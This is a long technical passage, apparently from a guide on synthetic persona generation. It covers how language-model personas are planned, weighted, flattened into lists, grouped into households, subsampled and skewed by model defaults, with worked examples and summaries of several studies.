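Some of the extra people may be unrealistic. Three language models rated between 93% and 99% of 1,000 personas as realistic. The personas rated unrealistic included a medical student with the financial skills of a hedge-fund manager. On the Big Five, 98% of the personas fell within the range of real people's answers. These figures are reassuring, but the language models' ratings could reflect the same narrowness that the method is meant to overcome.

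*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* deals with this by defining coverage in relation to real users. The program summarises each conversation with 19 features of the user's messages, such as their length and how often the user pushes back. It then calculates an error with two parts:

error = average distance from each real user to the nearest persona + average distance from each persona to the nearest real user

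The first part penalises leaving people out, and the second penalises personas who resemble nobody. After an evolutionary search similar to that of Paglieri and colleagues, simulated customers of an online shop scored 0.60 for coverage, compared with 0.05 for the default simulator and 0.61 for real conversations. However, each human group had only three conversations, while each simulated group had ten. In a blind test, 16 people judged the evolved customers to be human 80% of the time, the same rate as for real customers, compared with 47% for the default simulator.

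In the study's test with real people, a customer-service agent trained on these conversations completed 36.4% of tasks, compared with 29.5% for an agent trained only with the default simulator. It took unwanted actions in 10.2% of chats, compared with 18.6%. Both results favour the new agent, but with 239 chats in all, the seven-point gap in task success could easily be due to chance. The method needs a few hundred real conversations and makes personas more like the people in them. It can't be used for a product that nobody has tried yet, which is where Paglieri and colleagues think coverage is most useful.

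Coverage also applies only to the chosen axes. A set can cover every mixture of trust and patience without including anybody who uses a screen reader. And planning for a rare person doesn't guarantee that the simulation will produce one. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) cites earlier studies in which personas drifted towards a typical default, or in which combining several attributes distorted particular subgroups.

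The argument against coverage is strongest for surveys. *MatrAIx* (2026), which describes a collection of 8.3 billion persona records, states that a collection meant to represent a population needs more than believable individual profiles, and that simulated surveys need calibrated sampling.

### Weighting the results back to real proportions

Planners can include extra rare people and still estimate what the whole population thinks. Survey researchers call the first step oversampling. They then correct for it with weights:

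weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the set

Only 20% of the region's adults are rural, but suppose the planner makes ten of the 20 personas rural. Each rural persona gets a weight of 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.4, and each urban one gets 0.80 / 0.50 = 1.6. The weights still add up to 20. If 30% of the rural personas and 60% of the urban ones say yes to a question, the unweighted result is 45%. The weighted result is

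(10 × 0.4 × 30% + 10 × 1.6 × 60%) / 20 = 54%

This is the same as 20% of 30% plus 80% of 60%, as it should be.

The price is a smaller effective sample size. When the weights don't add up to 1, the formula is the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares:

20² / (10 × 0.4² + 10 × 1.6²) = 400 / 27.2 = 14.7

For the overall result, the 20 personas therefore give about as much precision as 15 equally weighted ones. If we treat them as independent random draws, the standard error of the overall result rises from 10.8 percentage points with four rural personas to 12.7 with ten. For the rural result alone, it falls from 22.9 to 14.5. This trade-off is worthwhile if the planner cares about rural people in particular. In practice, personas from one model tend to resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is greater than these standard errors.

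The re-sampling that Paglieri and colleagues suggest for sets with full coverage also reduces the effective sample size, and the reduction can be large. If most real people resemble a few of the personas, those few receive most of the weight. When one persona has half of the total weight, the effective sample size is below four, however many other personas there are. The weights also have to stay attached to the personas through every later step.

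A milder plan often achieves both aims. The planner can give each of the region's 12 combinations one persona and put the other eight personas in the most common combinations. With weights based on the independent plan, the effective sample size is about 18 out of 20. The set includes a rural graduate over 65, whom ordinary rounding would have removed. With more attributes, the planner has to choose which groups are guaranteed a place.

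Weighting can't help a group that has no personas, because there is nothing to multiply. Raising the weights of similar people can correct the totals, but the missing group's views are still left out. Suppose a clinic wants to accept only online bookings, which 70% of rural people under 65 but only 10% of older rural people support. Since the older group makes up a fifth of rural adults, true rural support is 58%. If the set has no rural people over 65, the planner can still raise the weights of the younger ones until rural people count for 20% of the total, but estimated rural support will be 70%.

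*SocioVerse2* (2026), a simulation system that draws on five collections of personas, gives researchers two options when none of the collections has anyone from a required group. It can add clearly labelled synthetic respondents so that the totals still match, or it can leave the group out and report the gap. Reporting the gap is safer for a survey, since the added respondents' answers would rest on a model's guess about the group. For a stress test, a guess may be good enough to show that the clinic needs a phone number.

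## Flattening the plan into a list of individuals

The region's plan has a count for each combination, such as five urban non-graduates aged 35 to 64, but the language model writes one persona at a time. Flattening turns that line of the plan into five separate entries. The procedure is short:

```
list = empty
for each line in the plan:
    if the count is missing, negative or not a whole number: stop
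    repeat (count) times:
        entry = a new copy of the line
        remove the count from the entry
        add the entry to the list
optional: shuffle the list, using a recorded seed
```

Here is a plan with four lines.

| Age | Place | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | Urban | 4 |
| 35 to 64 | Urban | 5 |
| 65 or over | Rural | 1 |
| Under 35 | Rural | 0 |

The resulting list has ten entries. Entries 1 to 4 are "under 35, urban", entries 5 to 9 are "35 to 64, urban", and entry 10 is "65 or over, rural". The last line of the plan produces no entries.

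Flattening can take only three lines of code in the programming language R, as maja shows in the mailing-list post *disaggregate frequency table into flat file*. The first line puts the table into one row per combination of attributes, the second repeats each row's number as many times as its count, and the third uses the repeated numbers to copy the rows, leaving out the count column.

Checking the count matters most when a language model wrote the plan. A program could treat a missing count as 1, but if the count should have been 5, the list will be four people short and still look normal. Making a new copy for each person also matters because, in Python, adding the same record to a list five times creates five references to one record. A later command that sets the first person's age to 41 then changes all five ages to 41.

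Shuffling changes only the order, and a recorded seed makes it repeatable. Microsoft's *Module tinytroupe.factory.tiny_factory* defines the base class for TinyTroupe's factories, which all share one random number generator with a default seed of 42. The second factory to use the generator starts where the first stopped, so creating the German population before the American one can change both. The base class's save function copies only a factory's own fields, not the shared generator, so a program that restores its first factory from a saved run may get different random draws for its second. The seed also doesn't affect the language model, so if the model writes a new plan, the same seed shuffles a different list.

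### What remains after flattening

Tallying a complete list recovers every count above zero. In the example, the tally is four, five and one. Most of what a planner might have written beside those counts is lost unless the entries have extra fields for it.

| Information in the plan | After flattening | How to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute values | Still in each entry | No change needed |
| Count for each combination | A tally of the complete list recovers it | Planned-count field |
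| Planned total | Missing | Store it once with the list |
| Combinations with a count of zero | Missing | Keep the original plan |
| Weights | Missing | Weight field |
| Reason for including a combination | Missing | Note field |
| Nested groups, such as towns within districts | Missing unless both levels are attributes | Field for each level |
| Links between people | Missing | Identifiers for people and households |

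The length of the list may not match the planned total. If the planner wanted 20 people but the counts add up to 19, the list has 19 entries and no sign that one is missing. A tally of the list also merges plan lines with the same demographics. If a plan has three urban graduates under 35 as typical customers and two more to test a student discount, the tally shows five, and nobody can tell which two were for the discount.

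A combination of traits may be missing from the list because the planner ruled it out as impossible, rounded its count down from 0.48 to zero, or never thought of it. Someone who sees only the list can't tell which, and the last two cases may need fixing.

Losing the weights can change a result. In the earlier example with ten rural personas out of 20, it would move the share who said yes from 54% back to 45%. The planner could recalculate the weights from a tally and the region's true shares, but someone who receives only the list may not know that it has too many rural people. Mobility's *Population And Surveys*, part of the documentation for a travel simulation tool, describes a safer arrangement in which each simulated person has a field, usually called `n_persons`, for the number of real people represented. The program uses this field to calculate trips, distances and emissions.

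Group membership can be lost even if every profile is intact. For the luxury holiday test, Salem and colleagues loaded American singles, couples and families from separate folders into separate simulated environments. Anyone who moved all the files into one folder would have to infer each persona's group from details such as a mention of children. Recording the group in each file would prevent this.

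### Identical entries

A combination with a count of five produces five identical entries. The language model gets the same instructions when it expands each one, so any differences between the finished personas must come from the expansion step.

This affects most of the region's personas. The largest-remainder plan puts 20 people into ten of the 12 combinations, and 15 of them share a combination with at least one other person. A plan for 1,000 people with the same 12 combinations would average 83 copies of each.

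Saved answers can make the copies identical. In the instructions for an early version of TinyTroupe, Salem and colleagues describe an optional cache that stores the answer to every call to the language model and returns it whenever a later call is exactly the same. Five identical calls would then produce the same persona five times. TinyTroupe also requires each persona's name to be unique within a simulation, so the copies would need at least different names.

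Putting a number in each prompt would get past the cache, but "person 3 of 5" does little to make the personas differ. It helps more if code adds details before expansion, such as an income, a household type or an exact age, which should be drawn at random in the right proportions. Oumi's planner can also cycle through a list of supplied examples in order. If a user asked for 100 personas and supplied the ten entries above as one list and ten hobbies as another, the two lists would repeat together, so all ten copies of the older rural resident would have the same hobby.

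TinyTroupe lets the user supply a function that modifies each persona after the model has written it. This function is a convenient place to add an identifier, but it can make the copies into different people only by rewriting their profiles.

### Ranges and missing values

A plan can use an age range such as "35 to 64", but a persona needs an exact age. The list gives only the range, so the language model has to choose from 30 possible ages. If it makes all five people in that range 45, the count by age group is still correct, but a survey about pensions would include nobody close to retirement. Income bands and categories such as "two or more children" have the same problem.

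A program can choose the ages instead. For five people aged 35 to 64, it could divide the range into five bands of six years and draw one age from each, which might give 38, 42, 51, 55 and 63. This guarantees a spread and is realistic enough if the population has similar numbers at each age. It works badly for an open-ended group such as 65 and over. If every age from 65 to 100 were equally likely, 44% of the group would be 85 or older, far more than in a real population. The program can avoid this by drawing ages in proportion to census figures for single years of age, preferably with separate figures for men and women because women live longer on average.

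In NVIDIA's Data Designer, a user can ask for a woman aged 25 to 45 and get a record from Nemotron-Personas. The range filters the records, and each record already has an exact age that fits the person's education, occupation and marital status. This is better than drawing an age separately, since a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old are likely to differ in all three. The dataset must have enough people in the range.

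Sometimes an entry has no value for an attribute. In Oumi's planner, this can happen when the user sets the rate of a combination of attributes, because the code that fills in the remaining attributes doesn't run for those entries. For example, if the user sets a rate for rural people over 65 and the plan also includes education, those people have no education value unless the user specified one. A simple check for empty fields would catch these gaps before the model fills them with values that aren't from the plan.

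### Spouses, households and colleagues

Suppose a plan includes two married people aged 35 to 64 who are meant to be a couple. Flattening produces two entries marked "married" with no link between them. The model writes each persona separately and invents a spouse for each, so both are married to people outside the set. Two people meant to be colleagues in the same office can likewise end up with different employers.

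Losing the links between people is usually harmless in an opinion survey, because a random sample of 20 adults from a large region would hardly ever include both members of a couple. The links matter when people share something or influence each other. In a traffic simulation, for example, two spouses who own one car can't drive it to different places at the same time. In TinyTroupe, personas can talk to one another, and the TinySocialNetwork environment restricts who can interact with whom, but someone still has to decide which personas know each other.

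The simplest way to record a household is to give its members the same household number. In Vivarium's simulated American population, each person has a household ID and a field for their relationship within the household. One ID isn't enough when people belong to several groups. The Institute for Disease Modeling's *covasim.population module*, which creates populations for simulating the spread of COVID-19, stores the identifiers of each person's contacts in separate lists for settings such as home, school and work.

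#### Copying whole households

Identifiers can store the links, but the planner also has to decide who belongs together. Thiriot and Sevenet (2020), in *Pairing for Generation of Synthetic Populations*, review several ways to do this. An early method by Beckman starts from survey records in which every person has a household identifier. It uses iterative proportional fitting to work out how many households of each kind an area needs, converts the results to whole numbers, and copies household records accordingly. It then uses the identifiers to find and copy each household's members.

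Flattening works the same way for households as for individuals, except that each copy of a household must get a new number. If a record of a widow and her adult son has a count of three and all the copies keep the number 12, the list has six people in one household.

Beckman's method matches the totals for households and accepts whoever lives in them. The resulting population could therefore have the right number of two-person households but too many people over 65. Later methods try to match the totals for both households and individuals, for example by accepting a household only if its members don't distort the individual totals. All these methods need records that already link people to households. According to Thiriot and Sevenet, such records are available in the United States, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, but not in many other places, including Belgium and Canada.

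#### Matching people without linked records

Without linked records, researchers can create households and people separately and then match them. One algorithm takes each household in turn and looks for a suitable head, then for a partner and children if the household needs them. When nobody suitable is left, it abandons the household. This can leave some people without a household and some households empty. Another version tries to move a suitable person from a household it has already built.

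Thiriot and Sevenet prefer to make the figures consistent before creating any links. Their method connects two types of thing, such as dwellings and households. The user supplies the number of each, the shares of different kinds, the chances that each kind has zero, one or more links, and the probability of each pairing. For example, large dwellings may be more likely to contain two households. These figures often come from different sources and contradict each other. At a minimum, the links have to add up to the same number from both sides:

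number of dwellings × average households per dwelling = number of households × average dwellings per household

A plan with 100 dwellings and an average of 0.9 households per dwelling has room for 90 households. If the plan also specifies 95 households, each in exactly one dwelling, five have no dwelling. The user decides which figures to keep, and the method adjusts the others. Thiriot and Sevenet used the method to generate dwellings in the French city of Lille with zero, one or two households each.

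They say the method wouldn't suit grouping people into households, probably because it considers two things at a time, while a family has to make sense as a whole. A woman of 30 could plausibly have a husband of 60, and a man of 60 could plausibly have a daughter of 28, but the woman can't be the daughter's biological mother. When records of complete households exist, copying them is safer for this task.

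A planner who wants couples in a small set should first check that the number of married people is even. If the plan has 11, at least one of them needs a spouse who is mentioned only in their profile, or the plan has to change.

### Using only part of the list

TinyTroupe's American example sets the population size at 30 and then has the factory generate 20 people. A list that was accurate for 30 may not be accurate for the 20 who become personas.

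If the program picks 20 of the 30 entries at random, each entry has a 10/30 chance of being left out. A combination with one person therefore disappears a third of the time. For a combination with two people to disappear, both have to be among the ten unused entries, and the probability is

(10/30) × (9/29) = 0.10

| People planned for the combination | Chance that none of them is used |
|---|---|
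| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 3% |
| 5 | 0.2% |

The losses add up in a detailed plan. If ten combinations have one person each, an average of 3.3 of them disappear, and the chance that all ten survive is only 0.6%. Groups can also disappear when people are drawn from a larger list. After expanding a table of 100 cases, maja drew ten at random, and the counts for the four groups went from 40, 30, 25 and 5 to 4, 2, 3 and 1. The smallest group kept one case, although it had a 58% chance of disappearing.

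Taking the first 20 entries of an unshuffled list is worse than selecting 20 at random. A plan for 30 adults in the region has nine people under 35, fifteen aged 35 to 64 and six aged 65 or over. If the list is in that order, the first 20 entries include everyone under 35 and nobody aged 65 or over. *Sample Design* (Hubbard, Lin and colleagues, 2016) defines a probability sample as one in which everyone has a known, non-zero chance of selection. A random selection of 20 from the 30 meets this definition because everyone's chance is two thirds, but taking the first 20 gives the last ten people no chance.

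A list can also be cut short by accident. Some services that run language models have content filters, and TinyTroupe stops with an error if a filter rejects a call, according to its instructions. In an unshuffled list, the missing people would be those at the end. Shuffling prevents this bias, but not the bias from a filter that rejects some kinds of people more often than others. For example, a profile that mentions drug addiction may be more likely to be rejected than one that mentions gardening.

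This problem doesn't affect Oumi's randomly drawn attributes in the same way. Each draw is independent, so the first 20 entries are as good a random sample as any other 20. But the plan doesn't fix how many entries get each value. The planner code also doesn't set a seed, so another run produces a different list unless the user's program sets one.

#### Stratified selection

Stratified selection divides the list into groups and takes a fixed share of each. Taking two thirds of each of the region's three age groups gives six, ten and four people, exactly what a plan for 20 requires. Plain random selection would include exactly four people over 65 only 37% of the time, and two or fewer about 8% of the time.

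Age groups alone don't protect smaller combinations of attributes. Systematic sampling is a good way to protect them. The program sorts the list by age and then by the other attributes, which puts identical entries next to each other. It then leaves out every third entry, starting from a random point. Each entry has a two-thirds chance of selection, but two neighbours can never both be left out, so a combination with two or more people always keeps at least one. The age groups keep their correct totals because their sizes (nine, fifteen and six) are all divisible by three.

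A combination with only one person still disappears a third of the time. If every combination has to appear, the program can take one person from each and then fill the remaining places at random. This gives people in small combinations a better chance of being picked than others, so the results need weights. If the plan had seven people in a combination and the program used four, each of the four gets a weight of 7/4, or 1.75. The planned count is worth keeping as a field because the weights are calculated from it. If the list has more than 20 combinations, 20 personas can't include them all, and the planner has to choose which matter most.

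If nobody needs the other ten people, it is simpler to make a new plan for 20. A longer list is useful as a reserve in case the model fails to produce some personas. Each replacement should then come from the same combination as the persona it replaces.

#### Keeping households together

Random selection is especially damaging to a list whose entries link to each other. If a married couple is among 30 entries and the program picks 20 at random, there is a 44% chance that it picks both spouses and a 46% chance that it picks only one, whose entry then contains the identifier of someone who was not picked.

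The solution is to select whole households. simuPOP, a program for simulating the genetics of populations, has separate functions for sampling individuals and families. One draws 100 random individuals, while another draws 100 pairs of siblings affected by a disease, together with their parents. simuPOP can also draw families of two or three generations. Selecting households makes it harder to get an exact number of people, because a family of five fills five places at once.

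The same care applies when a program divides a large population among several computers. Vivarium's plan is to split its simulated Americans into independent parts. People can interact only with others in the same part, so each household has to be kept together.

#### What a complete entry contains

Suppose the region has 600,000 adults and 30 equally weighted personas, so each persona represents 20,000 adults. If the planner uses only 20 personas and forgets to update the weights, the totals omit a third of the region's adults. The Mobility documentation recommends first checking whether the represented population matches the study area, which would catch this mistake.

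The table shows one entry from a set of 20 with the extra fields filled in.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Persona ID | P17 | Tells identical entries apart |
| Combination ID | C07 | Connects the persona to a line of the plan |
| Age group and exact age | 35 to 64; 52 | Keeps the plan's category and fixes the age |
| Education and place | No degree; urban | Describes the person |
| Planned count | 5 | Allows a check for missing people |
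| People represented | 30,000 | Weights the results |
| Household ID and relationship | H09; wife of P16 | Keeps a couple together |
| Group | Couples without children | Separates markets or nested groups |
| Note | Typical customer | Records why the combination is there |

NVIDIA's Data Designer includes a sampler for unique identifiers, and a few lines of code can add the other fields. The same code should attach these fields to the finished persona, because a language model might change one when copying them.

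The prompt needs the exact age and, for a couple, some facts about the other person, but not the weight or the planned count. A note such as "included to test telephone booking" could distort the persona, since the model might make the telephone the center of that person's life.

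## Writing a full person from each combination

Each entry in the flattened list contains only a few facts. One entry for the invented region might give an age of 52, no degree and an urban home. During expansion, the language model turns this entry into a whole person with a name, job, family, opinions and habits. The plan fixes only the age, education and type of area. The other details follow the model's own distribution, meaning the probability it gives to each possible job, family or opinion for somebody who fits the entry.

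The share of finished personas with some unplanned attribute u is therefore

share of u = sum over all combinations c of (planned share of c × model's probability of u given c)

Planning and rounding affect only the first factor. Suppose 44% of the region's adults are conservative, but the model makes only 22% of the personas conservative.

| Group | Share of the plan | Conservative in the region | Conservative among the personas |
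|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 40% | 35% | 10% |
| No degree | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| All | 100% | 44% | 22% |

The personas match every planned total, but their share of conservatives is half the region's. If 70% of conservatives and 20% of everyone else oppose a new bus lane, 42% of the region's residents oppose it, but only 31% of the personas do. A larger set would reduce the random error, but the estimate would still center on 31%.

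Income and outlook can shift in the same way. If the model tends to write older people as comfortable homeowners who enjoy their retirement, a survey about heating costs will understate hardship, even with the right number of older people.

### Four levels of generated detail

Li and colleagues measured this effect with about a million personas. They started from census data on the joint distribution of age, sex, race and state, then had six open models add different amounts of detail.

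| Type of persona | What the model adds |
|---|---|
| Meta | Nothing |
| Objective tabular | Income, education, occupation and similar facts, mostly chosen from fixed lists |
| Subjective tabular | The same facts, plus politics, religion, personality scores, habits and quirks |
| Descriptive | A free-form portrait, written directly from the census attributes |

The six models were Athene 70B, Nemotron 70B, two sizes of Llama 3.1, a Mistral model and a Qwen 2.5 model, all now far behind the best current models.

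For the 2024 US presidential election, the meta personas came closest to the real result. The simulated vote shifted towards the Democrats as the personas contained more generated detail. With descriptive personas, every state voted Democratic, whereas the Republicans actually won 31 states. Li and colleagues found a similar shift for 2016 and 2020, although the models had probably seen those results in their training data.

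They summarised the errors with an alignment score:

alignment = 1 − W(simulated result, real result)

W is the Wasserstein distance, which for a candidate's share of the vote is the gap between the actual and simulated shares. A perfect simulation scores 1. If a candidate won 45% of the vote in a state and the personas gave her 60%, W is 0.15 and the score is 0.85.

The maps in which the whole country turns Democratic come from a single pairing, in which Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and voted as them. A separate comparison, in which every model answered as the personas that every other model had written, provides the evidence that the problem is more general. Li and colleagues conclude from the scores that the bias is universal in simulations of this kind. The direction of the bias can differ, though, since they also found that Yi-34B, a chat model outside the six, leaned strongly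 to the right when it simulated the 2020 election.

The prompt for descriptive personas asked for diverse perspectives, backgrounds and personality traits. This probably had little effect because each call produced one person, and a single person can't be diverse. The template for subjective personas also had fields for ideology and party. Once the first model has filled in "Democrat", the second is unlikely to produce a vote for another party. The completed profiles may therefore already determine much of the election result.

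Li and colleagues also used the first 500 questions of OpinionQA, a collection of Pew survey questions and real Americans' answers to them. The 500 questions cover 15 topics, and the choice of persona type affected the alignment score more on some topics than on others. The researchers concluded that no existing method, including plain census attributes, reliably reproduces public opinion.

Another 20 questions covered subjects such as cars, education and films. The more generated detail the personas had, the more often they chose an expensive green car over a cheaper, less eco-friendly one, the liberal arts over science and engineering, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. The added detail changed the results, but there were no human answers to compare them with, so we can't tell which results are wrong.

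#### Cheerful profiles

To look for a cause, the researchers ran the profiles through TextBlob, a program that scores how positive and how subjective a text is. Both scores rose with the amount of generated detail. Words such as "love", "proud", "family" and "community" were prominent in the descriptive personas, while words about hardship or failure were absent.

Part of this increase may come from the format, since a table entry such as "Employed, Private" has no emotional tone, while almost any portrait in full sentences has some. The format is a weaker explanation for the missing hardship, which could plausibly affect answers about welfare, crime or health care. Li and colleagues didn't test this effect directly. To do so, they would have had to rewrite the same personas in a gloomier tone and repeat the survey.

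In their position paper, Li and colleagues mainly call for a more rigorous science of persona generation. The immediate lesson for a planner is narrower. If the survey is about politics, each entry should include the person's politics before it is expanded, with the share of each political group taken from real data.

### Populations written from personality scores

Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *The Personality Trap*, gave each of five models 826 completed personality questionnaires and no demographic attributes. For each questionnaire, the model wrote a person to fit the answers and assigned an age, gender, sexual orientation, race, religion, occupation, political orientation and location. The questionnaire has 24 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person is talkative or worries about debt. Three of its scales measure extraversion, neuroticism and psychoticism (a trait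 associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour), and a fourth measures the tendency to give socially desirable answers.

The table shows the average make-up of ten populations per model.

| Share of personas (%) | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 25.7 | 90.8 | 87.8 | 0.0 | 22.0 |
| Men | 44.8 | 9.0 | 8.9 | 100.0 | 77.9 |
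| White | 99.0 | 88.6 | 62.0 | 100.0 | 99.1 |
| Black | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Conservative | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 32.6 | 42.9 |
| Progressive | 34.6 | 16.5 | 8.7 | 65.4 | 37.2 |
| Christian | 12.9 | 3.8 | 0.1 | 76.3 | 61.2 |
| Agnostic | 84.7 | 91.1 | 99.9 | 23.2 | 36.9 |

Llama 3.2 3B wrote 826 personas of white heterosexual men in each of its ten runs. In all five models, the personas' average age was between 28 and 32. Most had jobs that require a good education, and nearly all lived in large American cities. None was Muslim or Jewish. The results hardly changed between runs (the share of women from GPT-4o had a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points), so generating more populations and averaging them wouldn't remove the skew.

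The personas reproduced the original personalities well. When they took the same questionnaire, their average extraversion was between 2.16 and 2.55 on a scale from 0 to 6, close to the 2.26 in the original answers. A planner who checked only the attributes in the plan would have approved all five populations.

Changing a planned attribute also changed unplanned ones. When Amidei and colleagues edited the questionnaires to give every persona the maximum psychoticism score, GPT-4o's share of progressives rose from 35% to 98%, and Llama 3.1 70B's share of conservatives fell from 43% to zero. Gender and sexual orientation also shifted, in ways that suggest stereotyping. Some research links psychoticism to liberal views, but the link is hardly strong enough to explain the absence of any conservatives.

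GPT-4o produced the original answers in an earlier study, while simulating 655 women and 171 men with an average age of about 19. The personas therefore had no human group whose race or religion they should have matched, though no real population is likely to look like any column of the table. The experiment is an extreme case, since most plans fix at least age and sex. Its figures are most useful as a warning about what models may supply for any attribute a plan leaves out.

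### When more detail helps

In *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that simulated personalities become more realistic as profiles become more detailed and realistic, and that this matters more than model size. Their conclusion looks like the opposite of the one Li and colleagues reached.

Their test uses how average personality changes with age, a pattern that is similar in many countries. DeepSeek-V3 answered a 120-question Big Five questionnaire as 600 personas in each of four conditions. The researchers measured how far the average scores at each age were from those of real people. The overall distance is the square root of the sum of the five squared trait distances, and lower is better.

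| Condition | Neuroticism | Extraversion | Openness | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profiles expanded from census data | 32.23 | 21.05 | 28.74 | 34.48 | 37.92 | 70.25 |
| Same profiles, with a request for honest answers | 26.50 | 24.39 | 30.80 | 29.16 | 30.50 | 63.45 |
| Profiles written like a novel | 9.98 | 30.80 | 11.92 | 27.55 | 25.95 | 51.21 |
| Fictional characters by human authors | 4.85 | 13.77 | 11.07 | 13.23 | 7.28 | 23.75 |

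The steady fall in the last column is weaker evidence that detail helps than it seems. One improvement came from asking for honest answers, which changed only the questionnaire prompt, not the profiles. The novel-like profiles were at least 2,000 words long and gave each person memories, goals and fears. They reduced the error in neuroticism by about two thirds but increased the error in extraversion by almost half.

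The largest improvement came from characters in literature, whose profiles the researchers took from Wikidata, a public database. This changed both the source and the quality of the detail. A model may also use details about a famous character from its training data that aren't in the profile. Average scores also don't measure variety, since they would match perfectly even if every 40-year-old persona had exactly the average personality of a 40-year-old.

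Bai and colleagues isolated the effect of detail better in a smaller experiment. They shortened five model-written profiles and had DeepSeek-V3 take the questionnaire 300 times with each short and each full version. All five personas answered more consistently with the full profile. For the two personas that were hardest to tell apart, a program's score for separating their answers rose from 0.08 with the short profiles to 0.92 with the full ones, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even if personas are consistent and distinct, a population of them may not have the right mix of people.

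The two studies are compatible because they used different measures and different sources of detail. Li and colleagues counted votes and opinions, and a model had invented all the added detail in their personas. Bai and colleagues averaged personality traits, and their best profiles came from human writers. Their standard personas showed the same cheerful tendency, being too agreeable, too conscientious and not neurotic enough. The novel-like prompt may have worked because it countered that tendency by explicitly asking for fears and an inner life.

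Other results also favour good sources over quantity. Hu and colleagues had a model base its personas on people's own posts, and even before any selection these matched human personality better than existing collections did. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* reports that personas with few attributes predicted advertising engagement, email clicks and reactions on social media better than richer, expert-designed ones. Prompt length didn't explain the difference, which the paper attributes to interference between attributes. Extra detail is worth adding when it comes from data about the target population or is needed for the question. Otherwise it mainly gives the model more chances to add its own defaults.

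### Why separate calls produce similar people

If the program expands the region's five identical entries for urban non-graduates in separate calls, no call includes a record of the people already written. Each call is a new draw from the same distribution, so if that distribution is concentrated on a few kinds of person, the model will keep writing those kinds.

If the model has a 60% chance of making somebody over 65 a retired teacher, three or more of the four older people in the region's set will be retired teachers 48% of the time. This can happen without an error in any single call, and each teacher may be believable.

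Names are a convenient way to measure this kind of repetition because a program can count them. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, tested 20 models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. They calculated the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories share a name:

collision rate = sum over all names of c × (c − 1) / (N × (N − 1))

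Here c is the number of characters with a particular name and N is the total number of characters. With ordinary prompts, the average rate was 7.3%, so in a set of 20 people, about 14 of the 190 possible pairs would share a name. On average, a model gave its most common name to more than a fifth of its characters, and Elara, Elias and Leo were among the top five names in English, Spanish, French and German. In the French stories, 16.6% of the characters were named Leo, compared with 0.7% of births in the French registry. Turning on a model's reasoning mode didn't reduce the repetition.

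These names belong to characters in short stories, and a persona prompt that specifies a country or an age may produce more varied ones. But the stories show that the problem persists in fairly recent models. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite earlier work that traces it partly to training on human ratings. Raters tend to prefer familiar text, so the training moves a model towards typical answers.

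Personas can be repetitive even when their facts differ. *Synonymix* (2026) describes a set of generated life stories that had different events but very similar structure and style. Several mentioned a "fluorescent lamp" or the "kitchen floor". Checking ages, jobs and names would not reveal this repetition.

Using several models adds less variety than one might expect. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers to each open-ended question from each of 25 models. The 50 most similar answers to a question came from about eight different models on average, and different models sometimes produced the same phrases word for word.

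*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that this study overstates the problem because it compared answers to the same question with answers to unrelated questions, and answers to the same question are bound to share some vocabulary and format. Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the study's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, with 15 newer models. The original answers fell into two main groups, rivers and weavers. In the repeat, 80.5% of the answers used a river, followed by a long list of rarer images.

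That is better for persona generation than if the model could produce only two kinds of person, because the rarer answers exist and changes to the prompt reliably increased diversity in their tests. But a program that makes a separate call for each persona would still get the equivalent of the river answer four times out of five.

### Adding attributes before expansion

The most direct remedy is to have code add details, such as income or household type, to distinguish identical entries before expansion. If the details come from real data, this also corrects the proportions. In the opening example, drawing each person's ideology from survey figures for their level of education would restore the conservative share to 44%.

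*Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) reports that independently run agents cluster on a model's default response. It proposes a similar order of work for answers, modelling the distribution of responses first and then assigning responses to characters. Paglieri and colleagues likewise set the population's diversity before describing each person in full.

Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) used the approach in *PersonaFactory* to generate 743,010 personas with three recent open models (Gemma 4 31B, Ministral 3 14B and GLM-4.7-Flash). In early trials, the most common occupations for Swiss personas were watchmaker and software engineer. The researchers therefore had code choose each occupation from a list of 575, regardless of the person's country. They also matched each person's digital skills to their field of work. The model then filled in the rest, including typing habits and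 common mistakes.

The watchmakers disappeared, but the method gives every country roughly the same mix of jobs. That is acceptable for Doan and colleagues, who wanted varied writing styles for AI training data. The method would be a poor choice for a survey of Switzerland, whose planner should draw occupations from Swiss employment figures.

Adding many attributes at random also creates contradictions. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, sampled 2,000 combinations of 26 attributes, from age and country to hobbies and physical appearance. They discarded 856, or 43%, because they were incomplete or inconsistent. Such a filter also changes the proportions of the sample, since it removes some values more often than others.

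#### Varied profiles with similar answers

Xiao and colleagues then tested whether the remaining 1,144 varied profiles led to varied answers. Eight open models, four of them trained for role-play, answered a 44-question Big Five questionnaire as each persona. The researchers compared the results with the answers of 2,058 real people and measured coverage as the share of those people whose answers were close to those of at least one persona.

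Coverage ranged from 6% to 80%. In seven of the eight models, the personas clustered more tightly than the humans. The most extreme case was CoSER-Llama-8B, a role-play model that gave the neutral answer 83.7% of the time. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 improved coverage only slightly.

Some assigned attributes had almost no effect. For example, political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in answers to 131 moral questions. Others, such as the Big Five personality traits, had far too large an effect. Each persona was assigned a low, neutral or high level of each trait, and in the models that followed these levels most closely, high and low personas differed by more than six standard deviations. In research on human personality, a difference of two is considered huge.

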